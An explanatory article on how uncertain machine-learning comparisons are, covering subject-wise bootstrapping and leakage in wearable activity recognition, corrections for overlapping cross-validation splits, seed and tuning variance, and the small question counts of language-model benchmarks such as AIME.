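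If researchers draw 304,070 windows from the pool, each of the 51 people supplies nearly the same share of windows every time, so the scores hardly vary. If they instead draw 51 people and keep all of each person's windows, some people appear two or three times and others not at all. The scores then vary about as much as they would if the researchers had recruited another 51 volunteers.

Yuan and colleagues published the spread between people on nearly the same recordings. Their forest's macro F1 had a standard deviation of 0.099 across people. For 51 people, that gives:

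1.96 × 0.099/√51 = 0.027

This is about 14 times the published margin. For these figures, Yuan and colleagues averaged a separate F1 for each person, while Chan and colleagues appear to have calculated one F1 from all the windows together, but that difference is unlikely to account for a factor of 14.

Drawing individual windows would explain the width of the published intervals well. The forest had a kappa of 0.665 on the four intensity levels, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.78 given how common each level is. At that accuracy, 304,070 independent windows would give kappa a margin of about ±0.002, close to the published interval of 0.664 to 0.667.

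However, the instructions released with the code, in OxWearables' *CAPTURE-24 Benchmark*, describe the opposite procedure, which draws 50 test participants with replacement, repeats this 100 times, and takes the interval from the resulting scores. Drawing people this way should have produced much wider intervals.

The researchers may have calculated the published intervals with an earlier version of the code that resampled windows instead of people. Or they may have resampled people but calculated an interval for the average of the 100 bootstrap scores instead of for the score itself. That would divide the margin by √100 and give about ±0.003, also close to the published figures. In either case, the published intervals are too narrow to describe how the models would perform on new people. The recordings and code are public, so anyone could check these explanations by running the bootstrap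 again.

They can also mislead readers about which model is better. On intensity, the forest's interval for macro F1 runs from 0.710 to 0.713 and the CNN's from 0.714 to 0.718. The CNN's lead of 0.005 looks well established because these intervals don't overlap, but with margins of ±0.027 they would overlap almost completely.

The same calculation gives much wider margins for the other datasets in Yuan's study. With so few people, the standard deviation is itself uncertain, so the multiplier has to be larger than 1.96 (3.18 for four people).

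| Dataset | Windows | People | Forest's mean F1 | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 3,900 | 4 | 0.416 | ±0.29 |
| ADL | 600 | 7 | 0.764 | ±0.17 |
| PAMAP2 | 2,900 | 8 | 0.753 | ±0.08 |
| RealWorld | 12,000 | 14 | 0.731 | ±0.07 |
| WISDM | 28,000 | 46 | 0.711 | ±0.04 |
| Rowlands | 36,000 | 55 | 0.700 | ±0.02 |
| CAPTURE-24 | 573,000 | 152 | 0.694 | ±0.02 |

Opportunity has more windows than PAMAP2, but its margin is almost four times as wide, partly because it has half as many people. CAPTURE-24 has 16 times as many windows as Rowlands, but its margin is only about a third smaller.

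### Comparing two models on the same people

Wide margins for each model don't mean that researchers can't compare the two. Some people are hard for any model to classify, perhaps because they fidget in their sleep or wear the watch loosely. If both models score badly on the same people, those people make both averages uncertain but hardly affect the difference between them. A paired comparison uses this by calculating the difference for each person first. If the two models' scores have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ across people, and a correlation r, then:

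variance of the difference = s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂

On CAPTURE-24, Yuan's random forest and the CNN trained from scratch had standard deviations of 0.099 and 0.094, and the CNN scored 0.014 higher. The published figures don't include the correlation between the two models' scores, so the table uses several assumed values.

| Assumed correlation | Standard deviation of the difference | Lead in standard errors, 152 people | Lead in standard errors, 10 people |
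|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.137 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.097 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.061 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.043 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the CNN's lead is four standard errors with 152 people, which is strong evidence that it is better on average. With ten people, the lead is only one standard error, which is too little to tell which model is better, even if each person contributes thousands of windows.

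Under the same assumption, the CNN's lead in Chan's benchmark is uncertain. With 51 test people, the difference has a standard error of 0.006, so the unsmoothed CNN's lead of 0.005 is less than one standard error, and the smoothed CNN's lead of 0.011 over the smoothed forest is about 1.8 standard errors. Because the crossover depends on leads this small, a different group of test volunteers could easily have moved it from 40 people to 100. The CNN's lead of 0.097 on the ten activities is far too large to be explained by the choice of volunteers, unless the difference between the models varies much more from person to person on that task.

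On RealWorld, where the two Oxford studies disagreed, Yuan's forest and CNN had standard deviations of 0.119 and 0.062. The difference between their scores must therefore have a standard deviation of at least 0.119 − 0.062 = 0.057, however strongly the scores are correlated. With 14 people, the forest's lead of 0.026 is at most 1.7 standard errors, so the two studies may have disagreed partly by chance. Yuan's result on ADL is much firmer, because the forest led by 0.350, which is more than three standard errors with only seven people, even if pairing doesn't reduce the standard error.

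Macro F1 for a whole test set needs more care because it is not an average over windows or people. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) gives a method for any score calculated from a confusion matrix. The method compares each person's counts in the matrix with the counts expected from the overall rates, sums the squared differences across people, and then accounts for how strongly each count affects the score.

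Suppose three people have 100 windows each, and a model classifies 95, 85 and 60 of them correctly. Overall accuracy is 80%, so the expected count is 80 per person and the deviations are 15, 5 and −20. Their squares add up to 650, so the standard error of the accuracy, clustered by person, is √650/300, or 0.085. Treating the 300 windows as independent would give 0.023. In practice, three people are far too few for the clustered calculation, which assumes a large number of people.

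Hong and colleagues also cover noninferiority tests, which check whether a model is good enough to replace another. Researchers decide in advance how much worse the new model may be. Suppose a watchmaker would accept a forest whose macro F1 is up to 0.02 below the CNN's, because the forest needs less computing power. With the same assumed correlation of 0.9, the forest in Chan's benchmark would be at most about 0.015 behind, at the usual 95% confidence, so the watchmaker could choose it. The same results rule out a large lead for the CNN, even though they don't establish that it is better.

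Pilot data can also show how many people a study needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true lead d at the usual 5% significance level:

people needed = (2.8 × standard deviation of the difference / d)²

With a standard deviation of 0.043, detecting a lead of 0.014 requires about 75 people in the test set, and detecting a lead of 0.005 requires about 590. No labelled dataset in Chan's list of wrist recordings has anywhere near 590 people.

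### An audit of overlapping windows

Many studies add another kind of dependence by letting windows overlap. If ten-second windows start every 2.5 seconds, they overlap by 75%, and a recording yields about four times as many of them. In September 2026, Shi, Zhang and Shi, in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, measured how far this can mislead a comparison. They distinguish three questions that a comparison might answer:

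- which model is better on these recordings
- which is better on new recordings of the same people
- which is better on new people

They began with simulations in which two models had the same true accuracy, 80%. A sound test at the 5% level should find a difference in 5% of such cases. They tried the ordinary method, which treats all windows as independent, and a correction that allows for correlation between neighbouring windows in a recording. For the question about new people, they also tried a test that calculates one difference per person.

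| Question | Windows treated as independent | Corrected for neighbouring windows | One difference per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| These recordings, no overlap | 5.4% | 5.9% | – |
| These recordings, 50% overlap | 8.5% | 5.5% | – |
| These recordings, 75% overlap | 16.9% | 7.2% | – |
| New people | 72.4% | 66.2% | 5.5% |

In this simulation, when two models were equally good on new people, the ordinary method still found a difference almost three times out of four. Each model suited some people better than others. With enough windows, a test can establish which model better suits the people in the sample, but not which would better suit the next person. Correcting for dependence between neighbouring windows hardly helped, because the correction still treated the sample of people as fixed.

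Shi and colleagues then gave one model a true lead of two percentage points and checked how often the 95% intervals contained it. For fixed recordings, the corrected intervals did so 93% to 95% of the time, depending on the overlap. Their coverage was lower, at 91%, in an earlier test with equally accurate models and recordings as uneven in length as WISDM's. The intervals based on people contained the true lead 94.9% of the time but excluded zero in only 14.1% of the simulations. A sound method can therefore miss a real two-point lead most of the time if there are too few people. The ordinary method reports more leads, including many that don't exist.

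The researchers also compared two real models, a random forest and MiniROCKET (a faster descendant of ROCKET). They used WISDM's phone recordings from 51 people and HARTH's thigh-sensor recordings from 22 people, and split both datasets by subject. Increasing the overlap between windows from zero to 75% produced almost four times as many test windows, but improved precision only as much as a 1.75- to 1.94-fold increase normally would. The table shows MiniROCKET's lead over the forest in percentage points, with ten-second windows and 75% overlap. Negative numbers mean the forest led.

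| Dataset and score | On these recordings | On new people |
|---|---|---|
| WISDM, accuracy | 9.7 (9.2 to 10.1) | 9.4 (7.0 to 11.8) |
| WISDM, macro F1 | 8.4 (7.9 to 8.9) | 8.8 (6.5 to 11.1) |
| HARTH, accuracy | −0.1 (−0.5 to 0.4) | −0.1 (−4.7 to 4.6) |
| HARTH, macro F1 | 13.2 (10.4 to 16.0) | 13.5 (8.3 to 18.7) |

On HARTH, the interval for the difference in accuracy is more than ten times as wide for new people as for the existing recordings. The models were almost equally accurate on the recordings, but either could be more than four percentage points better on people in general. An interval that includes zero therefore doesn't prove that two models are equally good. On WISDM, MiniROCKET's lead is large enough to be clear with either interval.

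On HARTH, MiniROCKET and the forest have equal accuracy, but MiniROCKET's macro F1 is 13.2 points higher. More than half of that lead comes from walking up and down stairs, two of the 12 activities, which together make up less than 2% of the windows. The forest did better on sitting, which makes up 52% of the windows. Wider intervals can't show whether stairs or sitting matters more, so Shi and colleagues advise choosing the score to suit the application before looking at the results.

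The intervals for new people can also be used to check the assumed correlation of 0.9 between a forest's scores and a CNN's. Their widths imply that the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 8 to 12 points across people, two to three times the 4.3 points that the assumption gives for CAPTURE-24. The scores behind these intervals come from other models and less data per person, so they are probably noisier. But if the standard deviation on CAPTURE-24 were also 8 points, the CNN's lead of 0.014 across 152 people would shrink from four standard errors to about two, and Chan's lead of 0.005 would be less than half a standard error.

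Shi and colleagues recommend that every comparison state:

- whether the claim concerns these recordings, new recordings or new people
- the score, and how the researchers averaged it
- the length and overlap of the windows
- the difference between the models on identical windows
- an interval for that difference, and the number of independent people or recordings behind it

If a model is meant for new people, the interval based on people should be the main result. For macro F1, researchers should keep each person's results from both models together when resampling, and recalculate the score each time. They can still use overlapping windows, which can help a device respond faster, but shouldn't count them as extra evidence.

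The audit covers two datasets and one pair of models, so the exact ratios will differ elsewhere. HARTH has only 22 people, which is few for some of the methods, and the intervals leave out most of the variation from retraining a model with another split or seed.

### When the same people appear in training and testing

All these calculations assume a subject-wise split. Without one, both the score and its margin are wrong. Saeb and colleagues measured the error in the score on UCI-HAR, which has 10,299 windows from 30 people. They trained random forests of 50 trees on 561 features per window. They divided the data into groups, by person for the subject-wise test and randomly by window for the record-wise test, and tested on each group in turn. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

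| People and groups | Error, subject-wise | Error, record-wise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 people, 2 groups | 27% | 2% |
| 30 people, 2 groups | 9% | about 2% |
| 30 people, 30 groups | about 7% | about 2% |

With two people, the subject-wise test trains on one person and tests on the other, so a high error is expected. The record-wise test gives a 2% error for the same two people because the forest was trained on windows from both. It also hides the benefit of recruiting more people, so a team that relied on it would conclude that two volunteers are as good as 30.

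The problem can be even worse in diagnosis, where everything recorded from a person has the same label. Saeb and colleagues give an example with four people. Two are healthy and walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed predicts the disease poorly here, and a subject-wise test would give roughly 50% accuracy. A record-wise test would give 100%, because the model could identify each person by their speed and output the diagnosis paired with that person in training.

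They simulated patients and healthy people, then tested each trained model on ten new simulated people to see whether the subject-wise or record-wise error was more accurate. The subject-wise error was close to the error on the new people, while the record-wise error was far too low. The gap narrowed as the number of people grew, because individuals became harder to recognise. They also reviewed studies that used phones or wearables to predict clinical outcomes and found that almost half had split their data record-wise.

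Subject-wise testing is unsuitable if a watch will learn from its own wearer, as the one in *TransfHAR* did. Saeb and colleagues accept this, and for personal models they suggest training on a person's earlier recordings and testing on later ones. Even for these models, dividing the windows at random would overstate performance, because near-copies would fall in both the training and test sets.

Subject-wise testing can also overstate error. With two groups, each forest learns from only 15 people, although the finished product could learn from all 30. Part of the gap between the 9% subject-wise error and the 2% record-wise error therefore comes from training on a smaller range of people, not from leakage. Testing on each person in turn largely removes this problem, but the error is still about 7%, more than three times the record-wise figure.

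The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gap comes from recognising people. UCI-HAR's windows overlap by half, so some of the record-wise advantage may come from readings shared between training and test windows. Separating the two effects would require repeating the record-wise test with windows that don't overlap.

Leakage can also make the error look too low while counting every window as an independent test makes its interval too narrow. If 10,299 windows were treated as independent, an error of 2% would have a 95% interval from about 1.7% to 2.3%. The error on people the forest had not seen was about 7%, far outside that interval.

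## One split, one seed, one round of tuning

Even a paired comparison over many people describes only one pair of trained models. If the researchers trained both models again, the scores would change, and a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 could change sign. A published score depends on which people were in the training and test sets, on the seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), and on the settings that the tuning search happened to find.

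### Measuring one source of variation at a time

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much each source matters on five tasks:

- classifying small photographs (CIFAR10) with a CNN
- marking which pixels of a photograph belong to which kind of object (PascalVOC), also with a CNN
- judging whether a film review is positive or negative (SST-2) with BERT, a pretrained language model
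- judging whether one piece of text follows from another (RTE), also with BERT
- predicting how strongly a protein fragment binds to a molecule of the immune system, with a small one-layer network

They first fixed each network's settings at reasonable values, then trained it 200 times for each source of variation, changing only that source's seed. The sources included the starting weights, the order of the training examples and the choice of data. To vary the data, they drew training examples at random with replacement and tested on examples they had not drawn. For tuning, they kept all these seeds fixed and ran 20 independent searches of up to 200 trials with each of three search methods.

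The choice of data caused the most variance. The starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the examples and, on average, the tuning searches. Researchers who retrain a network with several seeds and report the spread are therefore measuring one of the smaller sources of variance.

Drawing new data changed both the training and test sets, so the experiment doesn't fully separate their effects. But on the three classification tasks, the spread was close to √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error of an accuracy p on n independent test examples. That formula doesn't depend on the training set, so most of the effect probably came from the test set. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points with 250 test examples and 0.5 points with 10,000.

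None of the five tasks used sensor recordings. The choice of data probably matters even more in sensor-based recognition, because a test set with thousands of windows may come from only a few people.

Bouthillier and colleagues also found that the total variation was about as large as a typical improvement from one published record to the next on these tasks.

### Why it helps to vary everything at once

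Holding the data split fixed while repeating the training looks like a way to reduce noise, but it makes the average less reliable. If σ² is the variance of one run's score, k is the number of runs and ρ is the correlation between runs, then:

variance of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

More runs shrink only the term divided by k. Using the same test set for every run raises ρ, because its peculiarities affect every score. If the people in the test set happen to be easy to classify, all 100 scores will be too high, and so will their average.

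The ideal procedure changes everything in each run, including a new tuning search. On the tasks that Bouthillier and colleagues studied, 100 such runs took 1,070 hours, while 100 runs that reused the settings from one search took 21. The precision of the cheaper runs depended on what else varied:

| What varied in 100 cheap runs | Number of ideal runs with the same precision |
|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 2 at best |
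| Data only | 2 to 10, depending on the task |
| Everything except tuning | 2 to 100, depending on the task |

Each row takes the same 21 hours, so a team that already plans to retrain its models should change the data split and the other seeds each time.

The researchers then used the measured variances to simulate comparisons between two models. They called model A meaningfully better than model B if A would win at least 75% of paired runs, in which both models use the same split.

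| Rule for declaring A better | Declares a winner when the models are equal | Misses a meaningful difference |
|---|---|---|
| A leads by a set margin in one run | about 10% | about 75% |
| A leads by a set margin on average over 50 runs | under 5% | about 90% |
| A wins often enough in 50 paired runs | about 5% | about 30% |

The fixed margin was about two standard deviations, the size of a typical published improvement. Averaging 50 runs makes much smaller differences detectable, but they still fall short of a fixed margin. The last rule requires the 95% interval for A's share of wins to lie entirely above 50% and extend above 75%. If A won 24 of 30 paired runs, for example, the interval would be roughly 65% to 93%, and A would pass. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend at least 29 paired runs.

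These error rates apply to the average over all possible splits of one dataset. Enough runs can establish which model is better on that dataset, but every run uses data from the same people, so a different group of volunteers could produce a different winner. Older work on comparing models focused on this uncertainty.

### Correcting for overlapping splits

If a team divides its data at random ten times, using 80% for training and 20% for testing, any two training sets will share about 80% of their examples, and any two test sets about 20%. An ordinary t-test treats the ten results as independent, so it overstates the evidence.

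Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, derived a correction. The spread between splits understates the true variance of a single result, because whatever the splits have in common does not show up as a difference between them. On average, the observed variance is only σ²(1 − ρ). Dividing the variance of the average by this gives, for J splits:

variance of the average = observed variance × (1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ))

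The remaining problem is that ρ is unknown. Nadeau and Bengio assumed that a model's error on a test example depends on that example and on the size of the training set, but not on which examples the training set contains. Under this assumption, ρ is the share of the data used for testing. With n₁ training examples, n₂ test examples and an observed standard deviation s, the result is:

corrected standard error = s × √(1/J + n₂/n₁)

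In an invented example, one model leads another by an average of 0.015 over ten 80/20 splits, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across splits. The naive standard error is 0.02/√10, or 0.0063. The lead is 2.4 times this standard error, just above the 5% threshold of 2.26 for ten results. The corrected standard error is 0.02 × √(1/10 + 20/80), or 0.0118, so the ratio falls to 1.3 and the lead is no longer significant.

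The difference between the two methods grows as the team adds splits. The table assumes that the lead and its spread stay the same.

| Splits | Naive standard error | Naive t | Corrected standard error | Corrected t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0063 | 2.4 | 0.0118 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 0.0028 | 5.3 | 0.0104 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 0.0014 | 10.6 | 0.0101 | 1.5 |

With the naive method, a team can make almost any lead significant by splitting the same data more often. The corrected standard error never falls below 0.02 × √(20/80), or 0.010, so this lead would stay uncertain however many times the team split the data. The team would need more data to settle the question, which in activity recognition mainly means data from more people.

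Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction on samples of 300 examples from a letter-recognition dataset, using a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The uncorrected test rejected true hypotheses far more often than it should have. The corrected test was usually accurate or slightly cautious, and using more than 15 splits hardly improved its ability to detect real differences.

### Why no formula removes the problem

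The correction relies on an assumed value of ρ because ρ can't be determined from the scores alone. More generally, Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no estimator of the variance of K-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every possible distribution of data. K-fold cross-validation divides the data into K parts, called folds, and tests on each in turn after training on the rest.

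A small calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose the differences between two models across ten folds have an observed variance of 0.0004. Two very different situations could produce this figure:

- The true variance is 0.0004 and the folds are uncorrelated. The average then has a standard error of 0.006.
- The true variance is 0.0008 and the correlation is 0.5. The average then has a standard error of 0.021.

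The ten results don't show which of these cases holds, although a lead of 0.015 would be significant in one and well within the noise in the other. The theorem still allows useful approximations, but each needs a further assumption or a different way of dividing the data.

One alternative is to split the data into two halves that share no examples and compare the models in each. The two results are independent, so the difference between them shows how uncertain they are. Nadeau and Bengio used this idea for a second, deliberately conservative test. Zeng, Li and colleagues developed a newer version, SHARP, in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (2026). When they compared it with 12 other tests, SHARP had the best overall balance of false positives, power and interval accuracy.

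Halving the data is a drawback when the ranking depends on training-set size. A team with 60 volunteers would be comparing models trained on fewer than 30 people, and if the ranking changes near that size, the best model in the comparison may not be the best when trained on all 60.

Accuracy estimates from small datasets are uncertain under any validation scheme. In brain imaging, *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) found that a cross-validated accuracy had about a 5% chance of being at least ten points too high and the same chance of being at least ten points too low, whichever kind of cross-validation researchers used.

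### How much repeated splitting gains

Repeated splits still use the data better than one split. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) measured this benefit as "sample gain" in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*. A gain of five means that the average over several splits is as precise as the result from one split with a test set five times as large.

They used simulated data with 1,000 training examples and held out 20% of the data for testing. After 200 splits, the gains were:

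| Method | Sample gain |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 4.8 |
| Extremely randomised trees | 4.9 |
| Small neural network | 10 |
| Ridge regression on random features | 15 |

Testing on all the data instead of a fifth of it should give a gain of about five. The network gained more because its mistakes varied more between training runs, so averaging also cancelled some of them. On real tissue images and customer reviews, gains reached about 11 after 20 splits. Repeated splitting may therefore matter more for networks than for tree methods, though the direct comparison comes from simulated data.

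Retraining on the same split with new seeds is less useful, because it averages out mistakes that vary between training runs but not the luck of which examples are in the test set. If a method has no randomness in training, retraining gives the same result every time.

A team can estimate after about three splits whether more are worth the computing time. It takes the examples that two splits both tested and calculates how strongly the two models' errors on them correlate. Multiplying this correlation by the test share of the data gives a number ω, and the gain from K splits is roughly:

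K / (1 + (K − 1)ω)

With 20 splits, ω = 0.20 gives a gain of 4.2 and ω = 0.05 gives 10.3. Eve and colleagues found that ω predicted the gains reasonably well on simulated and real data. Their examples were independent, but a team with sensor data would have to split it by person, and a gain of five would still depend on the same volunteers.

More splits can also change which model ranks first. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,000 Yelp reviews. BERT had the slightly higher average accuracy, but with a single split it ranked first in only 24% of 50 repetitions. XLM-RoBERTa usually won, but its average was lower because it sometimes hardly learned at all. With 20 splits, BERT ranked first in 56% of repetitions. Averaging corrected the bias toward XLM-RoBERTa, but the ranking was still not much more reliable than chance.

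### When the number of folds decides the result

In *Statistical variability in comparing accuracy of neuroimaging based classification models*, Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues (2025) tested how much the cross-validation set-up affects a comparison between models. They trained a logistic regression on brain scans, then made two versions of it. They added random numbers to the weights for one version and subtracted the same numbers for the other, so neither had an advantage by design.

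An ordinary paired t-test gave significant results more often when the cross-validation used more folds or more repeats. On the largest of three datasets, going from one repeat to ten raised the share of significant results by 49 percentage points on average, while going from two folds to 50 raised it by seven. The corrected t-test gave fewer significant results, but its results still varied with the number of folds and repeats.

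These figures measure false positives only approximately, because each comparison used the same random numbers throughout and one version could really have been slightly more accurate than the other. Zeng and colleagues ran a cleaner check by making two copies of a dataset and shuffling the same share of labels in each, choosing different examples each time. The same method trained on either copy should do equally well on average, so a sound statistical test should find a difference in no more than 5% of cases.

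Across 420 combinations of data and settings, the t-test and the similar Wilcoxon test found a significant difference in about 19% of cases after one round of ten-fold cross-validation and in 77% after 30 rounds. Repeating the cross-validation gives a steadier estimate of each score, but these tests wrongly treat the repeats as new evidence.

The two studies differ on what to use instead. Jafrasteh and colleagues suggest McNemar's test or DeLong's test, which pool the predictions from all folds, because these tests' results depended less on the number of folds. But a test can be consistent in this way and still give too many false positives. On one dataset, Zeng and colleagues found false positives in 21% of cases with DeLong's test and 13% with the t-test.

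Researchers can also cherry-pick a result by choosing the statistical test and the number of folds and repeats. Jafrasteh and colleagues compared five ordinary classifiers, including a random forest and a small network, using four tests and 25 combinations of folds and repeats. On the largest dataset, no pair of models differed significantly in all 100 combinations of test, folds and repeats, but nearly every pair did in at least one. Most published comparisons do little to prevent this. Zeng and colleagues examined 210 biomedical studies from leading journals that described a test on cross-validation results clearly enough to assess, and 204 ignored the dependence between folds.

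### Picking the best of many variants

A researcher who tries many versions of a model on one test set and reports the best score will usually overstate the model's performance, because that score is partly due to luck in which people were in the test set.

Suppose every version has a true macro F1 of 0.70, and its measured score varies around that by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01, independently of the others. The expected score of the best version depends on how many the researcher tries:

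| Versions tried | Expected score of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.708 |
| 10 | 0.715 |
| 100 | 0.725 |

If the researcher compares the best-scoring of ten new networks with a single, equally good forest, the network will lead by 0.015 on average, but the lead will disappear on new people. In practice, the effect is often smaller because versions of the same model tend to fail on the same people. Some versions may also be better than others, so part of the lead can be real.

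Competitions have the same problem on a larger scale. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that with hundreds of entrants, the choice of winner is partly arbitrary, because another test set might have ranked the entrants somewhat differently.

The solution is to choose the version using people from the training group and use the test group only for the final score. Eve and colleagues treat tuning and early stopping as part of the method, provided that both use only training data. With repeated splits, this means tuning again within each training set. Matey-Sanz and colleagues did not meet this condition, because they chose the settings for their watch and phone networks using all 23 people.

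### Unequal tuning

Tuning one kind of model more than another can also decide a ranking, even if researchers never tune on the test set. Suppose two kinds of model are equally good, and the true macro F1 of each has a standard deviation of 0.02 across settings. If researchers can reliably identify the best settings they try, 100 trials will find settings about 0.050 above average and five trials will find settings about 0.023 above, so the kind of model given 100 trials will lead by about 0.027.

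A lead gained through extra tuning will hold up on new people, unlike one from picking the best test score, because the tuned model is better. But it is a mistake to credit that lead to the kind of model instead of the tuning. Bouthillier and colleagues cite reviews of recommender systems, network pruning and metric learning (which trains models to measure similarity) in which more careful comparisons changed the conclusions. On TabArena's smaller datasets, the network RealMLP trailed CatBoost when both had default settings but led when researchers used tuned ensembles of both. A lack of tuning may also have hurt the SVM that came second to last on HARTH.

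Equal tuning has no single definition. Giving each model 100 trials may favour a network with many important settings over a forest whose settings hardly matter, and the network's trials also take much more computing time. Giving both the same computing time would instead favour the forest. A team with a fixed budget should probably compare the models at that budget, while a researcher making a general claim should show how each model's score changes as the number of trials grows.

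### When one split is enough

The usual defence of a single split is that every method is trained and tested on the same examples. A new team can train its model once and compare it with years of published scores, without rerunning older models. Using ten splits can take ten times as much computing, which is more than many teams have available for large networks.

Bouthillier and colleagues accept the case for comparing models on the same examples, but object that a fixed test set is only a sample. If it favours one model, every later paper will repeat the same error. A benchmark can keep most of the advantages of a fixed test set by publishing several fixed splits, as MONSTER does with its five parts. This requires more training runs than a single split, but different teams' results remain comparable.

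One split can be enough when the lead is much larger than the variation between splits. In the earlier example, a single split would have a standard error of about 0.022, so a lead would need to exceed roughly twice that, or 0.044. A lead as large as the CNN's on CAPTURE-24's ten activities, 0.097, would be well above that threshold.

A single split can also be enough when the training and test sets are both large, which for sensor data would mean that each needs data from many people. Jafrasteh and colleagues suggest deciding in advance how large an improvement would matter, such as five percentage points, and then testing once, either on an independent dataset or under a preregistered plan.

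A company choosing between two finished models doesn't need to retrain them, because it will use those exact models. One test group is sufficient if it has enough people and resembles the customers. A researcher who claims that CNNs in general beat forests also needs to retrain the models with different seeds and training sets, because the claim covers networks that nobody has trained yet.

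## Language-model benchmarks with few questions

Researchers compare finished language models by giving them the same questions and counting the correct answers, so they don't need to choose a training-set size. But many popular tests are short. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, has 15 questions per paper, and researchers usually combine a year's two papers into one test of 30. Each question is then worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model gets half of them right, its score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or about 9 points, and a 95% margin of error of about ±18 points.

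Many current models differ by far less than that. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists at least 15 models that solved between 26 and 29 of 30 AIME problems.

### Scores that move while the model stays the same

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues repeatedly tested nine small open models on AIME 2024 and two other mathematics tests. They changed one part of the set-up at a time, such as the seed, temperature or top_p. The seed fixes the random choices a model makes while writing an answer, not those made during training. Temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely next word, and top_p restricts the choice to the most likely words.

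| What changed | Largest change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|
| Seed | 15 |
| Temperature | 15 |
| top_p | 8 |
| Computer cluster | 8 |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the variation between seeds as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but no model in their final results has a standard deviation above 9 on AIME 2024. The 15 is more likely the full range between the best and worst seeds. Some of the difference between clusters may also be seed noise that averaging did not remove. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 6 points between seeds, its ten-seed averages on five identical clusters would still differ by about 4 points from best to worst.

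Scores also depend on the wording around the question. Models trained to follow instructions did best with a prompt written for mathematics in the format used in their training, and lost accuracy without that format. A low limit on answer length also reduced scores because it cut off some solutions.

The researchers then retested published models under one set-up, with ten seeds for each AIME test. Most of the models in question came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. These all started from the same model, R1-Distill 1.5B:

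| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B, the starting point | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They also found none for STILL-3 or for Light-R1, which scored 53.0% against 52.3% for its larger starting model. Only DeepScaleR was clearly better across several tests.

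STILL-3 is a less obvious case than Open-RS. Its lead of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors, counting only the variation between seeds, so it is probably better on those 30 questions. On the 2025 questions its lead shrinks to 1.7 points, well within the noise. Running more seeds on the 2024 questions would not have revealed this, because each seed repeats the same questions.

Larger gains held up. OpenThinker, trained on worked solutions from a stronger model, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3% for its starting model. On AIME 2025 it scored 26.0%, compared with 7.3% for the starting model.

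Some later papers account for the problem. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of training methods, warns that a three-point gain from a single run is usually noise. *STEPS* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 63% to 89% for one model's AIME 2024 score of 77%, and avoids treating any single AIME gap as significant.

### Repeated answers, paired differences and related questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. A score then varies for two reasons: some questions are harder than others, and a model may answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. With n questions and K answers to each:

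variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance between answers/K) / n

Repeating the runs reduces the error from variation between seeds, but not the error from the choice of questions. At R1-Distill's accuracy of 28.7% on AIME 2024, one run on the 30 questions has a standard error of 8.3 points. The measured variation between seeds is 4.8 points. Because variances add, the choice of questions contributes about 6.7 points (4.8² + 6.7² ≈ 8.3²). Averaging ten runs lowers the total standard error from 8.3 to 6.9 points, and no number of runs can lower it below 6.7.

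Setting the temperature to zero makes a model's answers almost repeatable, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies from question to question, spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance above a half becomes 1 and every chance below a half becomes 0. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and having the model answer each question more times can't reduce it.

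Paired differences, which compare two models question by question, help for the same reason as with people, since both models tend to fail on the hard questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing can let researchers detect differences several times smaller, especially when most of the noise comes from the models' answers and they average it out.

Miller also works out how many questions a test needs. If each of two models has success chances spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models, the variance of the paired difference is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12. An 80% chance of detecting a three-point lead then requires about 730 questions. (Miller's own figure is 969, because the paper puts this variance at 1/9, which doesn't follow from its assumptions.) That leaves out the noise from random answers. With it, the same formula gives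 these detectable leads:

| Questions | One answer to each | Ten answers to each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33 points | 17 points |
| 100 | 18 points | 10 points |
| 500 | 8 points | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 3 points |

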